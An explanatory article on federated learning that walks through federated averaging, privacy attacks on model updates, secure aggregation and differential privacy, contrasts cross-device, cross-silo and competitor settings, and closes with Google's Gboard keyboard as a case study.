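# Cross-device, cross-silo and competitor-based federated learning, and why the difference matters for privacy

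## How federated learning works and how it can leak

Federated learning (FL) trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without first copying all that data into one place. Each party trains the model on its own records and hardware and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A coordinator combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016 with phones in mind. Phones hold messages and photos that are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to upload. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving this data on the phones and having "a loose federation of participating devices" do the training.

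Organisations soon took an interest too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, lists proposals in reinsurance, drug discovery and the mining of health records. The parties may be millions of phones, a handful of hospitals, or a few competing companies. The training procedure is much the same in each case, but the privacy risks differ, depending on what the parties exchange and who can see it.

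In federated learning, a client is a party that holds data, and the server coordinates the training. The global model is the server's current model. An update is the change to that model that a client computes and returns. A round is one cycle in which the server sends out the global model, clients train it on their data and return their updates, and the server combines them.

### One round, step by step

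A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a set of records, usually by gradient descent. This method calculates how fast the error would change if each parameter increased slightly, and the list of these rates is called the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

McMahan and colleagues named their procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. Avent and colleagues break it, and many of its variants, into five steps:

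1. The server picks the clients for this round. If they are phones, it may take only those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs gradient descent on its own records, perhaps passing over them several times, and ends up with its own slightly different model.
4. The clients report back and the server averages what they send.
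5. The server adopts the average as the new global model.

The average is a weighted one. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, all the clients in the round together hold $n$, and client $k$ finishes its local training with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, then the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Take three clients and a toy model with a single parameter, which stands at 2.0 when the round begins.

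| Client | Records | Parameter after local training | Change | Records × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +50 |
| B | 300 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −30 |
| C | 600 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +120 |

The new parameter is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 2.14. A plain average would give 2.2, because it would count A's 100 records as much as C's 600. Dividing the total of the last column (140) by the total number of records (1,000) and adding the resulting 0.14 to the old value gives the same answer. This method requires only the two totals, not the individual rows.

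Averaging separately trained networks may not produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two small digit-recognition networks on different sets of 600 examples. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg matches the second case because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

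In FedSGD, the simplest variant, each client computes one gradient and sends it. Longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the same paper's experiments, which matters a lot when clients have slow connections. It also affects privacy, because a single gradient depends much more directly on the records behind it than the result of many training steps does.

### Who sees what

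In plain FL the server sees the most, because it receives each client's update separately in every round that client joins. In the example, whoever runs the server knows that A holds 100 records and that those records pushed the parameter up by 0.5. Security researchers usually start by assuming that this operator is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious operator can also tamper with the process, for instance by sending out a model altered to make the clients' updates reveal more.

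A client sees the global model at the start of each round it takes part in. It never sees the other clients' updates, but it can sometimes infer their combined contribution from how the model changes. Suppose B takes part in two consecutive rounds and sees a parameter go from 2.0 to 2.14. If B also knows that the first round covered 1,000 records, it can calculate that the contributions summed to 140, then subtract its own −30 to find that A and C together contributed 170. With only two clients, the same subtraction would give B the other client's exact contribution. With thousands, the remainder combines too many contributions to describe any particular client.

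An outsider gets only the finished model. Some outsiders can only query the model and see its outputs (black-box access), while others have its parameters (white-box access). This distinction matters less for a model on phones, because the final model may be on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who fully compromises one of them has the parameters. Avent and colleagues also point out that the engineers who commissioned the training may see intermediate models from several runs.

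### Three kinds of leak

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes several privacy attacks, of which three concern the training data:

- *Data reconstruction* recovers the content of individual records, such as an image or a line of text.
- *Membership inference* determines whether a particular record was in the training set. This can be harmful by itself: if the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, being in it is a diagnosis.
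- *Property inference* extracts a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. No individual need be exposed, but for a company that share may be the secret.

Membership inference often relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on the records used to train it. An attacker who finds an unusually low error on a record can guess that it was in the training data.

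Reconstruction from an update is harder to picture because an update is a list of numbers. The oldest example in the FL literature comes from a footnote by McMahan and colleagues in the paper that introduced FL. Many language models have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and that parameter's gradient is non-zero only if the word occurs in the data. Anyone who reads a single phone's update can therefore list the words its owner typed.

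Other records can be recovered by division. In many networks, each unit of the first layer multiplies the input values by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For a single record, the gradient of the weights is the record itself times some factor, and the gradient of the bias is that same factor. If the record is (3, 5) and the factor is 0.2, the update contains (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives back (3, 5). With many records in the batch, the update contains only sums, and the division works only where a single record activated the unit. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed that this is less of an obstacle than previously thought, because subtracting a recovered record's share from the sums isolates other records,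 which can then be recovered the same way. A server that only observed the updates recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128.

That result holds for FedSGD and for networks with a fully connected first layer of the kind just described. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested a different attack, in which the server starts from a guessed image, computes the update it would have produced, and keeps adjusting the guess until the two updates match. The paper judged reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server improbable against modern image networks in realistic configurations, even when the update came from one image. It did not cover servers that tamper or attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the clients' data, and it leaves open whether the finding carries over to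 other kinds of data. Together, the two papers suggest that the danger depends heavily on the network and the training recipe. It is probably small in many well-built image systems, but federated learning does not by itself guarantee that.

*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, sorts attacks by whether they target the updates during training or the trained model. Defences fall into the same two groups. Input privacy means that nobody learns anything from the individual updates, and secure aggregation provides it. Output privacy means that nobody learns too much from the finished model, and differential privacy is the main tool for achieving it.

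### Secure aggregation

The server in the example needed only the total of the last column. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute that total without seeing the individual rows. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for phones, in which each phone adds random masks to its update and the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

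All arithmetic is modulo 10,000, that is, it wraps around like a clock face with 10,000 positions, so B's −30 becomes 9,970. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. Let A and B pick 4,170, A and C 2,685, and B and C 9,051. In each pair, one client adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 50 + 4,170 + 2,685 = 6,905.
- B sends 9,970 − 4,170 + 9,051 = 14,851, which wraps to 4,851.
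- C sends 120 − 2,685 − 9,051 = −11,616, which wraps to 8,384.

Each of these looks like a random number to the server. They sum to 20,140, which wraps to 140, the correct total, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The clients can mask their record counts the same way, and the server divides the first total by the total record count.

Phones make this harder because they can drop out. If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the server holds 6,905 + 4,851, which wraps to 1,756 instead of the true sum for A and B, 20, because the total still includes the masks that A and B shared with C. To fix this, each client splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client, so that enough of the survivors can jointly rebuild the missing masks. But if C was only slow, its 8,384 might arrive after the survivors have helped the server rebuild C's masks.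 The server could then add back 2,685 and 9,051, and the result would wrap to 120, which is C's contribution. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give every client a second mask that it shares with no partner. The survivors help the server remove the shared masks of a client that dropped out or the private mask of a client that answered, and an honest client never helps with both for the same party.

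If the server follows the protocol but tries to learn individual clients' data, the scheme is secure as long as unmasking requires the cooperation of more than half the clients. If the server may also misreport which clients have dropped out, unmasking must require more than two thirds of them.

An update has millions of entries, not one as in the example, so real clients do not exchange whole masks. Instead, each pair agrees on a short secret and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a mask as long as the update. With about a thousand clients and a million entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. To reduce the number of pairs, a successor called SecAgg+ has each client share masks with only some of the others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduced the server's workload for $N$ clients from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$.

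Secure aggregation does not hide the total, so B can still compute its 170. The finished model is also identical to the one plain FL would have produced, so it leaks any patient record that model would have leaked.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one protected unit of data. The unit may be a record, a person or everything a client holds, a choice with large consequences. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks one such unit. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

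$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one unit can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an outcome with a 1 percent chance without a person's data has at most about a 2.7 percent chance with it when $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most 1.1 percent when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Someone who sees the result therefore cannot become much more certain that the person took part.

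Practitioners often choose far larger values. The 2020 US census release used $\varepsilon = 19.61$, as NIST reports, and $e^{19.61}$ is more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. The analysis assumes the worst case, so actual leakage may be much lower, but it is difficult to estimate.

In FL the standard way to get the guarantee has two parts, clipping and noise. Clipping caps what one client can contribute. If the overall length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ of an update $\Delta$ exceeds a bound $L$, the update shrinks to length $L$:

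$$\bar{\Delta} = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

The server then adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $L$. Clipping has to come first because noise can only hide a contribution if its maximum size is known in advance.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the bound is 0.2 and the clients have equal weight, since weighting by records would let a big client exceed the bound. A's change of +0.5 shrinks to +0.2, while B's −0.1 and C's +0.2 stay the same. The sum is 0.3 and the average is 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the sum becomes about 0.07 on the average, which is about two-thirds of the average itself. With 3,000 clients, the same noise on the sum becomes less than 0.0001 on the average. This is one reason a method that suits phones can work poorly for three hospitals.

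Clients who do not trust the server can add the noise themselves. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a variant in which each client adds a little noise to its own update before the clients aggregate their updates, so that the combined update has enough noise. Each client can instead add all the noise it needs by itself, but then the noise adds up across clients and reduces accuracy the most. Either way, each round uses up some of the privacy budget $\varepsilon$, and whoever runs the training has to track the total across rounds.

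By definition, DP limits reconstruction and membership inference for the unit it protects, but NIST's taxonomy cites negative results from researchers who tried it against property inference. Such results are to be expected when the unit is a record, because the share of patients with diabetes in a hospital's data hardly changes when one patient leaves.

### What "the data stays local" leaves open

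The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gives the usual assurance that FL reduces privacy risks because "raw data remains locally on the sources". That is true, and was true of A, B and C throughout, but Avent and colleagues write that basic FL carries "no formal guarantee of privacy". Their 2019 definition of FL was mostly about where data is kept, with raw data staying in local storage and only narrow updates leaving it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), from a group at Google, proposed a replacement based on privacy principles, including data minimisation, anonymisation and the ability of outsiders to verify what the system does. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system the group has since built to meet these principles. It relies on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it runs.

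Knowing that the data stays local is not enough to know who might learn what. The server's operator, another client and the buyer of the finished model each see different information and may want to learn different things from it.

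## What distinguishes the three settings

The information that can leak also depends on who the clients are. A phone is one of millions of clients and holds one person's data, while a hospital may be one of six and holds records on thousands of patients.

Avent and colleagues drew the line that most researchers still use. In cross-device FL the clients are phones or other small devices. In cross-silo FL they are organisations, or the data centres of one organisation in different places. (A silo is a store of data that its owner cannot or will not merge with others.) The two settings typically differ as follows:

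| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Almost all clients, almost always | A fraction at any one time, often varying with the time of day |
| Failures | Few | 5 percent or more of a round's clients drop out |
| Main bottleneck | Computation or communication | Usually communication |
| Addressing | The server can contact each client by name | No client identifiers |
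| State | A client can take part in every round and keep working data between rounds | A client probably takes part only once |
| Split of the data | By records or by features | By records |

Avent and colleagues offer these as two examples and expect other combinations to occur. But Soudan, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks*, still sort clients into these two kinds and put a cross-silo group at two to a hundred members. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, found that many papers name neither setting, and that others have "cross-silo" in the title but deal with problems of FL in general.

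### Numbers, data and computing power

The fewer clients there are, the more each one contributes to the average. With equal weights, each of four hospitals contributes 25%, while each of 1,000 phones contributes 0.1%. Secure aggregation therefore hides a hospital's update less well than a phone's, and the noise needed to mask one client's contribution reduces accuracy more for the hospitals.

Each phone also takes part rarely. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical project has a pool of one million to ten billion devices, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round from a pool of 100 million, it makes a million selections in 1,000 rounds, so about one phone in a hundred takes part. Six hospitals training for 1,000 rounds would each send 1,000 updates.

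Organisations usually hold far more data than phones do. A hospital's update, for example, draws on many patients' records, which protects each individual patient. It protects the hospital less, because an average over its patients describes the hospital.

Silos can be small in practice. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects, and one researcher described institutions that each had a few dozen to the low hundreds of records. An update computed from so few records may be about as exposed as one from a phone, since the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi worked on batches of about that size.

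Computing power affects which defences a group can use. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, suggest that organisations may prefer homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read, to differential privacy, which reduces accuracy. They point out that a wrong word on a keyboard does little harm, whereas a diagnostic model has to be accurate. However, two of the people whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed, both at companies that supply FL platforms, mentioned efforts to develop homomorphic encryption but said it was too expensive even to consider for training. A third platform provider used no privacy-enhancing technology because it believed its collaborations did not require any.

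### Names, and one round after another

In cross-device federated learning, the server trains on a new sample of devices, such as phones, each round and keeps no list of them, whereas a cross-silo server can identify each client and include all of them in every round.

Whether the server can follow a client across rounds may matter as much for privacy as the size of the group. The server gets a single update from an anonymous phone but a series of updates from a silo. If hospital 3's updates look much alike for forty rounds and then differ in the forty-first, the server's operator knows that something has changed at hospital 3 and roughly when. Secure aggregation would only partly hide which hospital it was. The clients in a cross-silo project know who their partners are, as Huang and colleagues observe, so they can trace an odd movement in the global model to a short list of organisations.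 If there are only two clients, each can tell that the movement came from the other.

An advantage of named participants is that they can sign contracts. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed worked on projects with legal contracts, which covered matters such as the training protocol, the use of the model and penalties for violations. A contract does not stop anyone from analysing a model, but it gives the other parties a remedy if they find out. All the deployments also had one trusted party as coordinator. This supports the usual honest-but-curious assumption, but the interviewees came mostly from projects that had got under way, and such a sample would include few organisations that distrusted each other too much to start.

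### Splitting by records or by features

In the examples so far, each client has the same kind of information about different people or things. Researchers call this horizontal FL. *Federated Learning Systems in the Industrial Internet of Things*, a doctoral thesis at TU Wien (Blumauer-Hießl, 2025), gives the example of industrial pumps. A sensor on each pump records vibration in three directions, an expert marks the abnormal readings, and every client can train the same network on its own pumps.

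In vertical FL the clients have different information about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a shop in the same city that have many customers in common. A model that predicts, say, how much someone can safely borrow could use both the bank's record of their balances and the shop's record of their purchases.

The parties in vertical FL exchange something different from an ordinary update. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. For one customer, the bank holds the value 4 with a weight of 0.5, and the shop holds the value 3 with a weight of 1. The bank computes 2 and the shop computes 3, so the prediction is 5. The bank knows the correct answer is 4.5, so the error is 0.5. To adjust its weight, each party needs the error multiplied by its own value, which is 2 for the bank and 1.5 for the shop.

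Neither party has sent its customer data, but if the shop sees both the prediction and the error, it can subtract one from the other to get 4.5, the bank's figure for this customer. If the bank finds out the shop's weight, it can work out the 3. These numbers concern one identifiable customer, whereas a horizontal update combines many records. Encryption can hide them, but Avent and colleagues note that the method then usually depends on the type of model, and the arrangement may have no central server. Before training, the two parties must also find out which customers they share, and this tells each of them something new unless they take further precautions.

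Vertical partners tend to be in different lines of business, and one researcher Kuo and colleagues interviewed thought their interests therefore clash less. That is plausible for the bank and the shop, though they would compete if the shop started offering credit.

When clients share few customers and few features, federated transfer learning is meant to apply what is learned from one client's data to another client's problem. Soudan and colleagues mention a Chinese online retailer and an American social network as a possible example.

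### How reliable are silos?

Much of the secure aggregation protocol for phones exists to handle dropouts. Anyone building a system for six hospitals has a reason to leave those precautions out, because the protocol could be far simpler without them, but doing so is safe only if the hospitals stay connected.

Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, note that lost connections, misconfigured software, power cuts and bugs can still cause failures. They simulated such failures with four to ten organisations that trained an image classifier together for 20 rounds. The training used CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), two standard collections of 60,000 small photographs each. The researchers divided the photographs unevenly, as they would be in real life, and let one organisation, usually the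 one with the most data, take part in only two rounds, at the start, in the middle or at the end. In the basic CIFAR-10 setup with four organisations, the organisation with the most data held about two fifths of the training photographs.

The global model improved while this organisation took part, but the gain disappeared within a few rounds of its leaving. Taking part in two rounds at the end therefore helped the model more than taking part in two at the start. The finished model was still useful to the missing organisation if others held similar photographs. With four organisations on CIFAR-10, it performed clearly worse for the missing one than for the rest.

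The remaining organisations could also overrate their model. They tested it on their own photographs, without the missing organisation's, and on CIFAR-10 the scores came out too high. On CIFAR-100 this happened only when the division of classes was very uneven. Under the milder division, every class still had some test photographs left, and the scores hardly changed.

The study concerns accuracy, and only one organisation failed in each run. Stricker and colleagues assume that organisations fail less often than phones, which is surely right, but they do not measure how often. Their results still matter for privacy. If the shared model becomes more accurate when a large member joins and less accurate when it leaves, the other members can probably tell from the model alone when that member was present. If a factory drops out for a week, that may mean production has stopped.

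They also tested whether a score for each organisation's contribution could predict whose absence would do the most harm. The score approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member adds to the groups it could join. It identified the most important organisation. However, to calculate the score, the coordinator needs its own test data and must compare combinations of different clients' updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

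### A third column for competitors

Competition does not appear in the table by Avent and colleagues. Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, made it a criterion and added a third setting, industrial FL:

| Property | Cross-device | Cross-silo | Industrial FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | High | Low | Low |
| Number of data samples | Low | High | High |
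| Processing capabilities | Low | High | High |
| Stability (chance that a client takes part in a round) | Low | High | High |
| Competing clients | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns differ only in whether the clients compete. Brunner and Montuoro's example of ordinary cross-silo FL is two hospitals that work together. But in their introduction, they argue that two clients make suitable partners if their data are similar, and that cross-silo clients with similar data "most likely are competitors". They also call industrial FL a subtype of cross-silo FL. If so, some cross-silo clients do compete, and "not necessarily" would be a better entry than "no" in the middle column.

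Other researchers do not treat competitor-based FL as a separate category. Avent and colleagues write that cross-silo participants "may at the same time also be business competitors", and Huang and colleagues list competition among the open problems of cross-silo FL. By 2026, Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, in *Cooperate to Compete*, described many practical cross-silo projects as "inherently coopetitive", meaning that the organisations cooperate in training but compete in the market.

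Avent and colleagues are mostly concerned with incentives. A company may hold back if a rival that contributes little receives the same model, and the remedies they mention are payments, or better models for those who contribute more. Brunner and Montuoro worry instead that the rival will learn something about the company. A manufacturer might not mind a competitor having a better defect detector but still want to hide that it has begun making a new component. Payments do not address this concern. For privacy, then, competitors are worth treating as a separate case, even if they are formally a kind of cross-silo client.

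Avent and colleagues discuss differential privacy in the cross-silo setting, where clients often keep the final model to themselves. Outsiders are then less of a threat and other clients are likely to be more of one, so each client may want to add noise to its own update before sending it. If the clients do not threaten each other, the people whose data they hold may need differential privacy's formal guarantee instead.

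The name "industrial federated learning" is unfortunate, because it already had another meaning. Blumauer-Hießl, who co-wrote a paper on the subject in 2020, uses it for FL on industrial machines that run under different conditions in several factories. In that sense, "industrial" describes where the data come from, and all the clients may belong to one company. Brunner and Montuoro use the word to describe the relationship between the clients, so two rival insurers with no industrial machines would meet the criteria in their table.

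The two meanings overlap in practice. Blumauer-Hießl et al. interviewed thirteen people from eleven Austrian companies. An AI manager in logistics said that willingness to share models depended strongly on the use case, and that there was a fear of sharing them with direct competitors. A product manager in the same industry said that customers would share data if a contract protected it and they could see the benefit.

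### Four hard cases

A company with factories in Austria, Mexico and Vietnam might be unable to pool its data across borders. Avent and colleagues count federated training across such factories as cross-silo FL, and the example fits every row of their table. The factories do not compete, and the same company employs everyone involved, so the remaining concerns are outside attackers and the privacy of any workers or customers in the data. If the company sold the Mexican factory to a rival halfway through training, that factory would keep the same machines, data and internet connection, but the other two would now have secrets to keep from it.

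Hospitals often compete, although Brunner and Montuoro use them as their example of clients that do not. *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats hospitals in the same city as competitors, because they serve the same population, and hospitals in different cities as independent. Nguyen and colleagues describe three for-profit healthcare organisations that share some customers and want to train a model to detect diabetic eye disease. How much competition matters also depends on the model. Two neighbouring private hospitals may have little to hide from each other when they train a model to spot a rare infection, but they would have more to hide if the model predicted demand for knee operations.

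A federation of thousands of small clinics fits neither column of the older table. A group of 5,000 is far too big for cross-silo FL, and a clinic whose only computer is turned off in the evening is not very reliable. Yet the server can identify each clinic, sign a contract with it, and receive updates based on many patients, so each criterion has to be considered separately. With so many clinics, secure aggregation and noise work almost as well as they do for phones. But because the server can identify the clinics, it can track one from round to round if it sees individual updates. Two clinics on the same street may well be rivals, but neither can pick out the other's contribution from a sum of 5,000, so their rivalry hardly matters for privacy.

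The fourth case is Brunner and Montuoro's own. A company S sells predictive devices to two big manufacturers, C1 and C2, and proposes that they train a common model. S runs the server and competes with neither manufacturer, but C1 and C2 compete with each other, and C1 fears that C2 might time a new product by watching what C1 appears to be doing. A cryptographer at a financial company told Kuo and colleagues that outside clients were similarly reluctant. They "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and would deal only with the coordinator.

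Suppose C1 and C2 make brake parts, and a third customer uses the same devices to make dental implants. Its data may look much like theirs because the machines are the same, but it sells to different people. So Brunner and Montuoro's assumption in their introduction, that customers with similar data are likely to compete, is only a reasonable rule of thumb.

Whether a client has competitors depends on who else takes part, while its number of records and computing power do not. Tan and colleagues represent competition as a matrix in which $s_{i,j} = 1$ if clients $i$ and $j$ compete and $s_{i,j} = 0$ if they do not. A single "yes" or "no" for the whole group cannot show which clients compete, since ten clients form 45 pairs, of which perhaps three are rivals.

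Even the grid is too simple. Nguyen and colleagues replace its ones and zeros with a number for how strongly each pair competes. The hospital examples suggest that this number should also depend on the task, and it can change over time. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) models an established company that trains with a newcomer to its market. A partner that was harmless in round 1 may be a rival by round 500, when it has already received 500 versions of the global model.

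Tan and colleagues use their grid to decide who may help whom. Their rule forbids any client's data from reaching a competitor, even through other clients. Suppose hospitals A and B compete and C is in another city. If A helps C and C helps B, then A has indirectly helped B, so the server must cut one of the two links. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) builds on the same idea and also excludes clients that benefit without contributing. The rule is meant to stop competitors from benefiting, but it should also limit leaks, since a client that receives nothing derived from A's data cannot extract A's secrets from what it receives.

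Each client has to tell the server who its competitors are, which is a small disclosure. A larger problem is that the rule works only when some clients are not rivals. If C1 and C2 are the only clients, it allows no collaboration. If they want a common model anyway, each has to accept that the other will receive something that depends on its data.

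## Cross-device federated learning in phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, was one of the first products to use federated learning. By 2019 it had more than a billion installs. It suggests the next word as people type, so after "I love you" it might offer "and", "too" and "so much". To make good suggestions, Google needs a model of how people write to their friends, but few people would want to send a company their messages to train one. Google first trained the model on people's phones, which sent back only updates to the model. It has since added several layers of protection, and in its latest system the typed text leaves the phone in encrypted form.

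### The 2018 experiment

Gboard's older model was essentially a table of 1.25 million sequences of up to five words. Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, tried to improve on it with a small neural network that had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They trained the same network twice, once in a data centre and once on phones.

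The data-centre version learned from 7.5 billion sentences by US users who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. Google had anonymised the snippets and cut them to a few words each. For the federated version, the text stayed on the phones. A phone could take part if it was in North America, had at least two gigabytes of memory, and was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each round needed 100 to 500 updates. Training took 3,000 rounds over four to five days, and 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences, about 400 each.

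The researchers then measured how often the top suggestion matched the word the user actually typed.

| | Older model | Trained in data centre | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged snippets | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions that users tapped (live) | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

The live figures are lower partly because they count the times when someone opened the keyboard and typed nothing.

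Both networks clearly beat the older model. The federated network did better than the other on text from phones, tied on logged snippets, and was slightly ahead in live use, though it had trained on only about a twelfth as many sentences. This is probably because its sentences better matched what people type. The logs held shortened text from Google's own apps only, while the phones held unshortened text from other apps too. Hard and colleagues point out that the two runs used somewhat different versions of gradient descent, so little can be concluded from the small gap between them. The experiment did show that training on phones need not make the keyboard worse.

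The system Hard and colleagues described had no secure aggregation or differential privacy, and they acknowledged that users had to trust the server not to examine individual updates.

### Who would want to spy on a keyboard

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed. They could also reconstruct the order of the words, and so the sentences. Mixing sentences into small batches or adding noise on the phone did not stop them. Whoever runs the server is in the best position to carry out this attack, so users had to place a lot of trust in that operator.

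Outsiders are also a worry because every phone with the app receives the finished model, and a language model can memorise unusual strings, such as an address or card number that somebody typed often.

Another participating phone is much less of a threat. It could compare two successive global models and subtract its own update, as client B did with the toy parameter, but in a later Gboard round that would leave the combined contribution of some 6,500 strangers. The phone has no information about who they are, and it probably won't take part in the next round. Its owner also has no obvious use for what a stranger typed, whereas a company may care a great deal about what its rival is doing.

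The exception is someone who controls thousands of phones, or can pretend to. Suppose the server runs a round with one real phone and 6,499 simulated ones. Secure aggregation correctly returns the sum of all 6,500 updates, but the server made up 6,499 of them and can subtract them to get the real phone's update. This is a Sybil attack, which means an attack that uses many fake identities. *Federated Learning in Practice*, a paper from Google, called a scalable defence against it an open problem for cryptographic secure aggregation.

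### Adding differential privacy

To protect against outsiders, Google trained the keyboard models with differential privacy. This is harder on phones because the usual analysis of private training relies heavily on the server choosing each round's participants at random, so that an observer cannot tell whether a given person took part. But a phone takes part when its owner plugs it in, and the server has little control over that.

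*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how Google avoided the problem with DP-FTRL. Ordinary private training adds fresh noise in every round, and the noise accumulates. DP-FTRL instead controls the noise on the running total of all updates. If that total carries noise of +3 after the first round and should carry −1 after the second, the server adds −4 in the second round. Much of the earlier noise therefore cancels. The guarantee needs no random selection, but it depends on how many rounds any one phone joins and how far apart those rounds are. Google put a timer on each phone that kept it from taking part again, typically for two to six days.

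Xu and colleagues express the privacy loss in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which is easier to add up over many rounds than $\varepsilon$. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the rare outcomes that would reveal most. A training procedure $A$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit and for every $\alpha > 1$,

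$$D_\alpha\big(A(D) \,\|\, A(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha$$

A smaller $\rho$ means more privacy, and two procedures with $\rho = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$ cost at most 0.3 together. For Gaussian noise there is a helpful picture. Take the logarithm of how much likelier a result is with someone's data than without it. In the worst case this number follows a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\rho}$. The familiar $\varepsilon$ roughly marks a point far out on the curve's tail, and $\delta$ is the small probability left beyond it. A standard formula converts one into the other:

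$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Google's first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, came out in 2022 with $\rho = 0.81$. Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty others, usually with at least 6,500 phones per round. Some of the next-word models show how the guarantee depends on the supply of phones:

| Language | Estimated phones available | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | $\rho$ |
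|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |

The model for Brazil had a far stronger privacy guarantee than the model for Portugal, even though it trained for nearly seven times as many rounds, because the server could go much longer before using the same phone again. A large population of phones is not enough for a strong guarantee. The US model had a large population, but its timer let a phone return after only 48 hours, compared with 144 in Brazil.

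Gboard's neural language models kept their quality when trained with differential privacy (DP). In live tests in five European languages, users picked suggestions from these models 3 to 8 percent more often than those from the older word-sequence models. The differences from earlier neural networks without DP were mostly a fraction of a percent, in both directions. Pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of training on people's text. Google then required DP for every new neural language model launched in Gboard. By 2024, more than thirty such models had $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, according to *Federated Learning in Practice*.

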